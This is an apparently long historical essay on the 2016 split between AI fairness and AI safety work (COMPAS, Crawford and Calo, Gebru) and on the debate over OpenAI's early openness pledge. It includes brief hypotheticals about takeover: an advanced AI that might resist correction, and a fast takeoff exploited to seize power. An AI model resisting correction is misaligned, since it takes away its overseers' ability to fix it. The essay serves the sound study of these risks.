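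ProPublica's *Machine Bias* begins with two arrests for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who is black, was 18 when she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80. Vernon Prater, who is white, was 41 and had already served five years for armed robbery when he stole tools worth $86.35. COMPAS rated Borden's risk of reoffending at 8 out of 10 and Prater's at 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving eight years for another theft.

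Two people are weak evidence, since a reporter can always find a striking pair. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* provides better evidence by following 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years. It counts a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
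| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Wrongly labelled higher risk, as a share of those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Wrongly labelled low risk, as a share of those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, as a share of those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe first told ProPublica that the study's results were not correct and did not reflect how the model performed. In a longer reply that July, it argued that its scores predicted reoffending about equally well for black and white defendants. The last row of the table supports this argument, because a "higher risk" label meant roughly the same thing for both groups.

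Both sides can be right about the numbers because the two groups had different rearrest rates, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Imagine two groups of 1,000 people, where 500 people in the first and 300 in the second will reoffend. A score flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend, so it seems to treat the groups equally. In the first group, it flags 300 reoffenders and 200 of the 500 people who won't reoffend, or 40% of them. In the second, it flags 180 reoffenders and 120 of the 700 people who won't reoffend, or 17%. Unless the score predicts perfectly, the designer can't remove this gap without making the score unequal in some other way.

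This does not fully clear COMPAS. ProPublica also compared defendants of the same age and sex, with the same criminal history and later behaviour, and found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. Rearrest rates may themselves be unfair if the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct.

Whether this is an accident in the paper's sense depends on what Northpointe's designers wanted and expected. If they wanted a score that treated everybody alike, but aimed for accuracy and never noticed who bore the errors, that would be a rather typical accident. An objective that counts only accuracy gives no weight to how the errors fall, just as the robot's objective gives no weight to the vase. Amodei and colleagues even say that they really want to avoid harm to other people's interests, of which side effects are one form.

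Tim Brennan, a founder of Northpointe, told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that "accuracy goes down" without them. If he expected unequal errors and accepted them for the sake of accuracy, they were not an accident, though defendants would suffer the same harm either way.

A third possibility is that someone used the score for a purpose its designers had not intended. Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, and in 2013 the prosecution and defence agreed on a plea deal that recommended a year in jail. The judge saw Zilly's scores, rejected the deal and gave him two years in prison. After Brennan's testimony, the judge reduced the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without COMPAS. It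 would be hard to call the extra six months a failure of the objective or of the learning process.

The definition suits engineers, who can try to fix results they did not intend. It is much less useful for deciding which harms deserve attention, because the same errors could result from an accident at one company and a deliberate choice at another. Outsiders may also be unable to tell which it was. Northpointe, for example, did not disclose how it calculated its scores.

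Amodei and colleagues expect the danger to grow as systems act more independently, and write that systems that only make recommendations to people, "such as speech systems", usually have fairly limited potential to cause harm. COMPAS only makes recommendations, but it could affect Zilly's sentence because a judge trusted it. Many critics of automated decisions worried about this kind of trust.

Still, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes one experiment on distributional shift that also bears on fairness. The aim is for a speech recognition system trained on standard recordings to detect when its output is uncertain on noisy or accented speech. Existing systems handled such speech badly and usually assigned too much confidence to their mistakes. If a system keeps misunderstanding people with a particular accent, that is a fairness problem as well as a distributional shift problem.

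### Crawford, Calo and the charge of distraction

Fairness researchers had been meeting since 2014, when Hardt and a colleague from Princeton held the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that the founders at first struggled to convince other researchers that there was much to discuss. Hardt recalled that most people believed "humans were biased and algorithms weren't", and thought the subject silly. By 2016 the workshop filled a hall at New York University's law school, and Google and Microsoft were its only corporate sponsors.

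These researchers mostly worked on mathematical definitions of fairness, and their workshop was not a protest against AI safety. The public objection came from Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft. On 25 June 2016, days after *Concrete Problems* appeared, the New York Times published her article on discrimination by AI, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (Crawford, 2016). She complained that warnings from people like Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called this "hand-wringing" a distraction from problems AI might already be making worse at work, at home and in the courts. Her examples included ProPublica's findings about COMPAS.

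She ended by observing, in a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to "affluent white men", for whom a machine predator might be the biggest threat. For people who already faced bias, she wrote, "the threats are here". This may explain why some dangers got more attention than others, but it can't show that the neglected dangers are greater or that the popular ones are unreal.

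Crawford was criticizing Musk and Bostrom. She may well have finished her article before she could read *Concrete Problems*, whose authors shared some of her impatience with talk of superintelligence. Their paper therefore cannot be a reply to her, and her article is not evidence that they ignored her.

On 13 October 2016 she made a more careful case in *Nature* with Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. Crawford and Calo (2016) argue that fears about the future of AI are distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use. Hospitals, courts, banks and employers relied on AI without an agreed way to measure its lasting effects on people. They cite a 2013 study in which Google searches for first names common among black people were 25% more likely to bring up ads for criminal-records searches. They also cite a study of computer-generated "heat maps"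 in Chicago, meant to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. It found that the maps made the police more likely to target certain people but did not reduce crime.

Crawford and Calo describe three existing ways of dealing with concerns about AI's social effects. Companies can follow rules and fix problems as they arise, designers can consult the people who will use a system, and philosophers can devise thought experiments, a category in which Crawford and Calo include Bostrom's superintelligence. They consider all three valuable but insufficient, and want a fourth, "social-systems analysis", in which researchers from many disciplines examine how a system affects everyone concerned, from the first idea to regulation. Such an analysis could conclude that nobody should build the system.

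One of Crawford and Calo's examples could also have come from *Concrete Problems*. Researchers had trained a system to predict which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most cases, but it recommended sending high-risk patients with asthma home. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records as needing further care. This fits the definition of an accident in *Concrete Problems*, since the designers wanted one thing and badly chosen data led the system to do something harmful that they had not expected. An engineer would correct the data or the model, but Crawford and Calo would also ask which hospital guidelines and insurance policies had shaped the records, because these could mislead the next system too.

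The charge of distraction is harder to establish. Talk of future risk can take researchers or money away from present harms only if some of them would otherwise have been available for that work, and Crawford and Calo offer no evidence that they would have been. Musk, for example, was worried about advanced AI and might not have spent his $10 million on problems with sentencing software. Crawford and Calo's argument is stronger for public attention, since a newspaper has limited room for articles on the dangers of AI. But their main complaint, that nobody had an agreed method for studying the effects of deployed systems, would be just as serious without any talk of future risk.

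### Looking for contact

The reference lists suggest that the two groups read little of each other's work. *Concrete Problems* and Crawford and Calo's *Nature* article share two references, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt. Both are about controlling advanced AI, not fairness. Crawford and Calo do not cite *Concrete Problems*. They mention the work on interruption as Google's proposal for a "red button" and treat it as an example of companies taking precautions to avoid outside scrutiny, which is an odd way to describe a theoretical paper about how machines learn. *Concrete Problems* does cite Calo, but for a 2011 law review article on robotics.

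The acknowledgements in Concrete Problems name 29 people who gave feedback or discussed the paper with its authors, including staff from OpenAI, MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute. None of them wrote any of the six fairness works. Hardt, then a researcher at Google, had co-written one of those works and is not on the list. He may still have talked to Amodei or Olah, since colleagues don't thank each other for every conversation, but no record of them talking has turned up.

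Google's managers seem to have been more nervous about research on fairness, which raised the subject of racial discrimination, than about research on accidents. According to Simonite, Google published its first research paper on fairness in machine learning in 2016, after managers had spent months debating whether the company should enter a public discussion of discriminatory code. Amodei and colleagues, by contrast, thank the Google Brain team for "encouraging us to publish this work". Part of the fairness debate may have taken place in the same months as that encouragement, though Simonite does not date it. The difference is little evidence about Amodei and his colleagues, who had no obvious control over the fairness paper.

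The two groups' best opportunity to meet was a series of four White House workshops on AI, held between May and July 2016 in Seattle, Pittsburgh, Washington and New York. Crawford and Calo helped to organise them. The Pittsburgh workshop, on safety and control, took place a week after *Concrete Problems* appeared. Some of its authors could easily have attended, but without a list of participants nobody can tell whether they met Crawford or Calo there. No shared panel has come to light.

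None of the six authors is known to have replied to the *Nature* article. By the standard used here, they had heard of fairness as a concern and set it aside as outside the paper's scope. There is no record that they encountered the later objection that work like theirs drew attention away from present harms.

The other agendas contain even less about discrimination. Russell and colleagues come closest when they warn about racial gaps in income, but this concerns who loses a job rather than how a machine judges people. MIRI's two agendas do not appear to discuss discrimination, which is unsurprising given their subjects. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention it either, although the founders wanted the benefits of AI to reach everyone. Steinhardt's 2015 essay, which *Concrete Problems* names as one of its inspirations, does touch on the related danger of opaque systems in positions of power.

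### Timnit Gebru's warning

Timnit Gebru later became one of the best-known critics of bias in AI, but in June 2016 she was still a doctoral student in computer vision at Stanford, where Steinhardt was also studying. She was using pictures of parked cars to estimate the income and politics of American neighbourhoods. ProPublica's report made her wonder whether the crime data in her own research reflected biased policing.

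That December she attended the main machine-learning conference, then called NIPS, and counted six black people among some 8,500 participants. According to Simonite, she wrote on Facebook afterwards that she was worried about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community", not about machines taking over the world. She argued that if the field excluded many people, its technology would benefit a few and harm a great many.

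Gebru published her criticism at the time, directing it at AI researchers in general rather than at any particular agenda. It came six months after *Concrete Problems* and a year after OpenAI's founding, too late to affect either. Her main concern was who the researchers were, whereas Crawford and Calo objected to what researchers studied. The two complaints may be connected, since a more varied group might have chosen other problems.

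Gebru is not known to have published any criticism of OpenAI's founding in 2015 or 2016, and there is no evidence that any of the founders read her Facebook post. Some of them may have seen it, since they belonged to the community she was addressing. Gebru did not become part of the fairness movement until the summer of 2017, when she joined a Microsoft research group, and she did not attend the movement's workshop in 2016 or 2017.

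In September 2018 Gebru joined Google as co-leader of its Ethical AI team. She sat near Jeff Dean, a founder of Google Brain whom Amodei and colleagues had thanked in *Concrete Problems* for helpful discussions. Her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, had moved to Google in 2016 to work on ethical problems in AI. Mitchell remembered that people at first seemed to appreciate what she said, "and then nothing happened". Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on large language models. She says that Google fired her, while Google says that she resigned.

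### How far apart the two fields are now

Roytburg and Miller (2025) have since tried to measure how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, the broader field that includes fairness research. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they used keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then examined who had co-written papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Of the pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were assigned at random.

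These data show a real separation between the fields, but some of the figures are less striking than they seem. Roytburg and Miller report that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, and conclude that contact depends on a small elite. When the labels are assigned at random, the figure is still 52.9%, so most of this concentration is unrelated to safety and ethics. By their own keyword count, 51% of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields.

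Roytburg and Miller also define safety very broadly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reclassified 4,317 of the same papers. It kept 81.1% of their ethics labels but only 27.3% of their safety labels, and put most of the other "safety" papers under reliability or general machine learning. Part of the gap that Roytburg and Miller found may therefore be between ethics and ordinary technical research, whose authors might not say they work on AI safety. *Concrete Problems* contributed to this breadth, because Roytburg and Miller took some of their safety keywords from surveys organised around its five problems.

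Some people have worked on both AI safety and fairness. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a young engineer whom Gebru invited to a workshop for black AI researchers in 2017, later co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a close reading of the original paper that Crawford and Calo had not attempted.

None of this can settle what happened in 2016. Roytburg and Miller's data begin in 2020, after the dispute over Gebru's subject had become much more public, and the researchers acknowledge leaving out the work that shaped both fields. A divide in 2020 could have grown out of choices made in 2016, or out of separate conferences and funders that came afterwards. Their study also measures contact by joint papers, not by reading, citation or conversation, so the six fairness works that Amodei and colleagues cited would not count.

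## OpenAI's founders and the objection to openness

Crawford and Calo thought that talk of superintelligence distracted people from more urgent harms. OpenAI's founders faced almost the opposite objection, from people who took superintelligence as seriously as they did and thought giving it away would be disastrous.

### What the founders promised

In their December 2015 announcement, the founders promised to encourage publication and share any patents. Altman went much further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, saying that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. When Levy asked whether its work could surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone".

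Levy also asked whether openness would help a Dr Evil. Musk said the founders had debated that question quite a bit. Altman argued that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, much as good people together contain the bad ones. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else.

In private, Altman had planned some limits on openness. When he proposed the laboratory to Musk in June 2015, he wanted an ongoing conversation about which work to open-source. Two later emails appear in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of trial exhibits. In the first, from October, Altman suggested that he and Musk start a "Safety Board", which would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In the second, from November, he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise human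 safety. He also wanted to mention this rule in the researchers' contracts. Musk objected to other parts of the November plan, but not to this rule.

OpenAI's announcement stated no explicit limit on openness. The founders came closest when they wrote that AI should be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely".

### Scott Alexander's argument

The best-known objection came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. In *Should AI Be Open?*, published on 17 December, Alexander (2015) quoted the founders' sentence without the word "safely". He may have shortened it, or OpenAI may already have changed its page.

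He begins with a story about an alternative 1920s, in which rich and clever people worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They discover how to build a bomb from the parts of a Model T car and post the instructions to every household, but anyone who makes a small mistake blows up half the world.

Alexander then sets Dr Evil aside and imagines a race between two other people. Dr Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test hers for as long as necessary. Dr Amoral doesn't worry about this and just wants to finish first. He wins any fair race because he skips the tests. Dr Good's only hope is a head start, which she might get if the best researchers join her, but which she would lose by publishing her results.

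Suppose Dr Good discovers how to build a superintelligent machine and needs 12 months to make it safe. Dr Amoral needs only two months to build one once he knows how. If she keeps the discovery secret and he makes it himself 18 months later, he finishes in month 20, eight months after she does. If she publishes at once, he finishes in month two, ten months before she does.

Alexander acknowledges that the argument depends on two assumptions. One is a fast takeoff, which he illustrates with an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and has started to build a ring around the sun by 1 February. If progress is slow, he expects many roughly equal AIs that people can adjust until they cooperate. He concedes that OpenAI's plan makes most sense in that case, because the main worry is then who controls the AIs.

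The other assumption is that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. Alexander points out that Google Maps, after years of work and testing by millions of users, still sometimes directs drivers off cliffs. Google can correct the program, but a machine more powerful than its makers might resist correction. If AI were easy to control, Dr Amoral's carelessness would matter much less. But with a fast takeoff, Alexander would still keep the research secret, since Dr Evil could use an obedient superintelligence to seize power.

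He also doubts that openness would bring much benefit, and considers several things the founders might be afraid of:

| Possible fear | Alexander's reply |
|---|---|
| One company dominates a slow, controllable AI | People feared this about Microsoft, but Apple and Google overtook it |
| AI makes the rich richer | Software costs almost nothing to copy, and companies give away very complex programs |
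| A company uses AI to become too powerful | The government can regulate it or break it up |
| Someone with AI becomes stronger than the government | This could happen only if AI improved too fast for the government to respond, and then openness is dangerous |
| A company takes over the world in secret | This would be bad, but much less bad than human extinction |

Alexander's fourth reply is the cleverest, because it uses the founders' fear of a single all-powerful AI against them. An AI can escape every existing check on power only if it improves very fast, and in that case he thinks nobody should publish the plans. His third reply is weaker because it assumes that a government would notice the danger and be willing to act, though a rich company might persuade it not to. He also compares how bad the outcomes are without estimating how likely they are. A corporate takeover could be the more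 important danger if it were far more likely than extinction.

Alexander knew that several of the founders and funders had read Bostrom, and hoped they knew something he didn't. He also hoped they had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". Altman had proposed such a process to Musk weeks before. If the founders had described it in public, Alexander could have argued about whether it would work.

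### The emails of 2 January 2016

The Future of Life Institute, which Musk helped to fund, also published Alexander's essay on 17 December. Sixteen days later, Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind, sent Musk a link to it. DeepMind was the rival that OpenAI's founders feared most, and Musk had wanted to call OpenAI "Freemind" to contrast it with what he considered DeepMind's plan to rule everyone.

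Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange. Hassabis wrote to Musk about the interviews in which Musk and Altman had praised open-source AI. He said that openness would not magically solve the safety problem, and that there were good arguments that it was "actually very dangerous". He said the essay explained some of the more obvious arguments and that there were other important considerations, which he did not list. He asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

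Musk forwarded the email to Altman, to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and to Ilya Sutskever, its research director. Sutskever replied by restating Alexander's argument that if takeoff is fast and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, openness helps someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe one. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

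Musk answered "Yup". Judging by the time stamps, he had forwarded the email about six minutes after Hassabis sent it, and the whole exchange took an hour.

Sutskever's summary is accurate, apart from one change of emphasis. Alexander's main villain is careless, while Sutskever's word "unscrupulous" suggests someone closer to Dr Evil. The difference matters because Altman's public answer to Dr Evil, that many good AIs would restrain a few bad ones, doesn't help if the good AIs are also out of control. Sutskever did not offer that answer or any other counter-argument, and he did not say how likely he thought a fast takeoff was.

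### How the exchange became public

In early 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, claiming that it had abandoned its founding promises. On 5 March, OpenAI (2024) replied by publishing several of his old emails, with Hassabis's name blacked out. Its leaders used the exchange to argue that Musk had understood the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In the main text of their post, they ended the quotation from Sutskever just before the words about recruitment. The press also focused on Musk. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) concluded that he had agreed to keep some of the science private.

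The trial of Musk v. Altman in Oakland, California, revealed who had written to Musk. According to The Verge, the chain came out on 1 May 2026 as Exhibit 516, with Hassabis named as the sender.

The jury had to consider what OpenAI had promised, not whether he was right about openness. The judge told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026). Musk's "Yup" made it awkward to complain that OpenAI had failed to open-source its technology, but his lawyer, Steven Molo, still did so in his closing argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

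### Whether Hassabis got an answer

The released chain ends with Musk's reply to Sutskever and contains no reply to Hassabis. Musk may have answered Hassabis in person or in a separate email. Neither side in the lawsuit had much reason to produce a polite email to a competitor. TokenFeed's *Demis Hassabis lived in Elon Musk's head rent free*, a weak source, mentions a 2016 email in which Musk called a dinner with Hassabis "extremely alarming".

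OpenAI's leaders heard the objection, and Sutskever gave his colleagues a reasoned response to it within the hour. Hassabis had asked for counter-arguments, but there is no sign that anyone sent him any or told him that they partly agreed. The founders do not seem to have replied publicly to Alexander either.

Hassabis had his own interests too. DeepMind was competing with OpenAI for researchers, and on the day of the launch Altman had warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers". The founders could easily have dismissed the email as a rival's attempt to discourage them, but Sutskever, to his credit, discussed the argument rather than Hassabis.

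### The concession and the reason for delay

Sutskever's remedy was to publish now and stop later, which would work only if OpenAI knew when to stop. In the example above, Dr Good needs to be more than ten months ahead. If Dr Amoral works half as fast, every month of secret work puts him one month further behind, so she has to stop publishing more than ten months before a discovery whose date she can't predict. If takeoff is as fast as Alexander imagined, a machine that looks alarming comes only weeks before one that nobody can stop. OpenAI would therefore have had to decide in advance what counted as "closer". Sutskever did not suggest a test, and the Safety Board had no known rule for this.

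Sutskever's remedy makes more sense if progress is gradual, because there would be plenty of warning, but Alexander's objection is also much weaker in that case. Sutskever had accepted a form of the argument that did not require OpenAI to do anything in 2016.

Recruitment was a problem for the founders. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. The following February, Brockman reported that Google was paying one researcher $165,000 a year in cash and $600,000 in stock. OpenAI's standard new offer was a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, less than half as much. Researchers also want to publish, because it builds their reputations, and offering them that freedom would cost OpenAI less than matching Google's pay.

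The founders' public reasons may still have been sincere. They could have believed both that sharing research was good for the world and that it helped with hiring, and in their private emails they often worried about one company controlling AI. But Sutskever's email contradicts what Altman had told Levy three weeks earlier, that even superhuman AI would be open source. Altman received a copy, and the released chain contains no objection from him.

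The researchers who joined because OpenAI was open had the most reason to complain, since its research director already expected the openness to be temporary. They may have known this if Altman carried out his plan to put the release rule in their contracts. The public had no such notice, so other laboratories and funders had to judge OpenAI by a policy that its founders did not expect to keep.

### What OpenAI said in 2016

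OpenAI quietly began to qualify its position. In March 2016 a fact-checker from *Wired* sent Brockman some questions, and he showed Musk his proposed answers. He wrote that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk replied that this sounded good. Brockman was willing to tell a magazine roughly what Sutskever had told his colleagues, although he left out recruitment.

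Brockman repeated Altman's argument that many agents of similar ability could keep a bad actor in check, but added that he did not claim to have all the answers. His wording is much more careful than Altman's in December. Nothing connects this caution to Hassabis, though, and Altman had considered limits on releases before Hassabis or Alexander objected.

Two months later, Google's policy staff asked to speak to Brockman, apparently because they feared OpenAI would persuade people that all closed-source AI was wrong. He told Musk he planned to reassure them. He qualified OpenAI's openness on commercial grounds, not safety grounds, saying that OpenAI had no objection to companies keeping work private and might one day earn revenue itself.

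Dario Amodei, who moved from Google Brain to OpenAI that year, raised the matter with the founders, according to Tad Friend's October 2016 *New Yorker* profile of Altman. Amodei told them that 20 to 30 people in the field, including Bostrom, thought OpenAI's goal was to build a friendly AI and then release its source code. Altman said OpenAI did not plan to release all of its source code, but asked that nobody try to correct the impression, since that usually made things worse. When Amodei asked what the goal was, Brockman said it was to do the best thing there was to do, and admitted that this was a little vague.

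Amodei's question reached the people in charge, who told him what OpenAI would not do but could not yet tell him what it would do. The profile also made Altman's position public, ten months after he had told Levy that everything would be available to everyone. But a remark in a long magazine article is a poor substitute for a statement by the organisation, and Altman had just explained why he preferred not to make one.

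### Bostrom's paper on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) examines openness more carefully than Alexander did. He considers the practice of promptly releasing all source code and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas, and he thinks it mostly does good in the short term. It spreads useful techniques, though the effect is small because companies like Google and Facebook already publish so much. A laboratory that is more open than its competitors probably also speeds up research, at least on basic theory, and he expects faster progress to be beneficial for some time.

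Bostrom worries about the period when advanced AI is near. If everyone has the same code and ideas, the leading projects will be close together. A project may then lose the race if it uses a safety method that delays it or makes its system less capable. Dr Good faces the same problem, but Bostrom's version can arise whenever the leader believes that a competitor will overtake it during testing, even if no machine goes from cow-level to superhuman intelligence in a month.

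Bostrom thinks openness about safety methods and about a project's goals is probably good in both the short and the long term. Whether openness about code and science is good may depend on whom one wants to help, since people alive today have more to gain from getting advanced AI soon than future generations do. In the 2017 journal version, Bostrom adds that openness may make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits, which was the founders' main hope. He recommends partial openness, which would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

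Bostrom also independently supports what Sutskever had written about hiring. He observes that the most talented young researchers have the most to gain from showing their work, so a laboratory that wants to hire them has a reason to be open "quite independent of any altruistic concern".

Bostrom thanks 20 people for their help with the paper, including DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Christiano, who later joined OpenAI. None of the 20 appears to have worked at OpenAI at the time, although Bostrom mentions the new laboratory in his introduction. He may have talked to its founders without thanking them. He had met Musk in Puerto Rico, and Amodei knew what Bostrom thought OpenAI was planning. But there is no record that the founders read the paper or replied to it in 2016.

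By that summer they could have stated their private view without seeming eccentric. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, argued that complete secrecy and complete openness were both really bad. She thought researchers could share papers more freely than code, since reconstructing a working system from a paper is hard. She also suggested publishing the part of a program that defines its goal and withholding the part that pursues it, so that outsiders could check the goal without being able to run the program. She wanted the leading companies to agree on guidelines.

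### The charter of 2018

OpenAI stated the policy itself in its charter of 9 April 2018. It committed to publishing most of its research for the time being, but predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce this in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The idea of publishing most research now and less later is very close to what Sutskever had written 27 months earlier. The growing importance of sharing safety research resembles Bostrom's distinction between openness about safety and openness about everything else.

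The objections of 2015 and 2016 may have contributed to this policy, but by then OpenAI's leaders had other reasons to publish less. In July 2017 Musk warned Sutskever and Brockman that China would do whatever it took to obtain their work. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, told Musk that an underfunded laboratory working in the open might simply be helping Google "for free". Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman less than three months before the charter appeared, and said that Karpathy was right. Karpathy's argument was about losing to Google, and he did not mention Dr Amoral.
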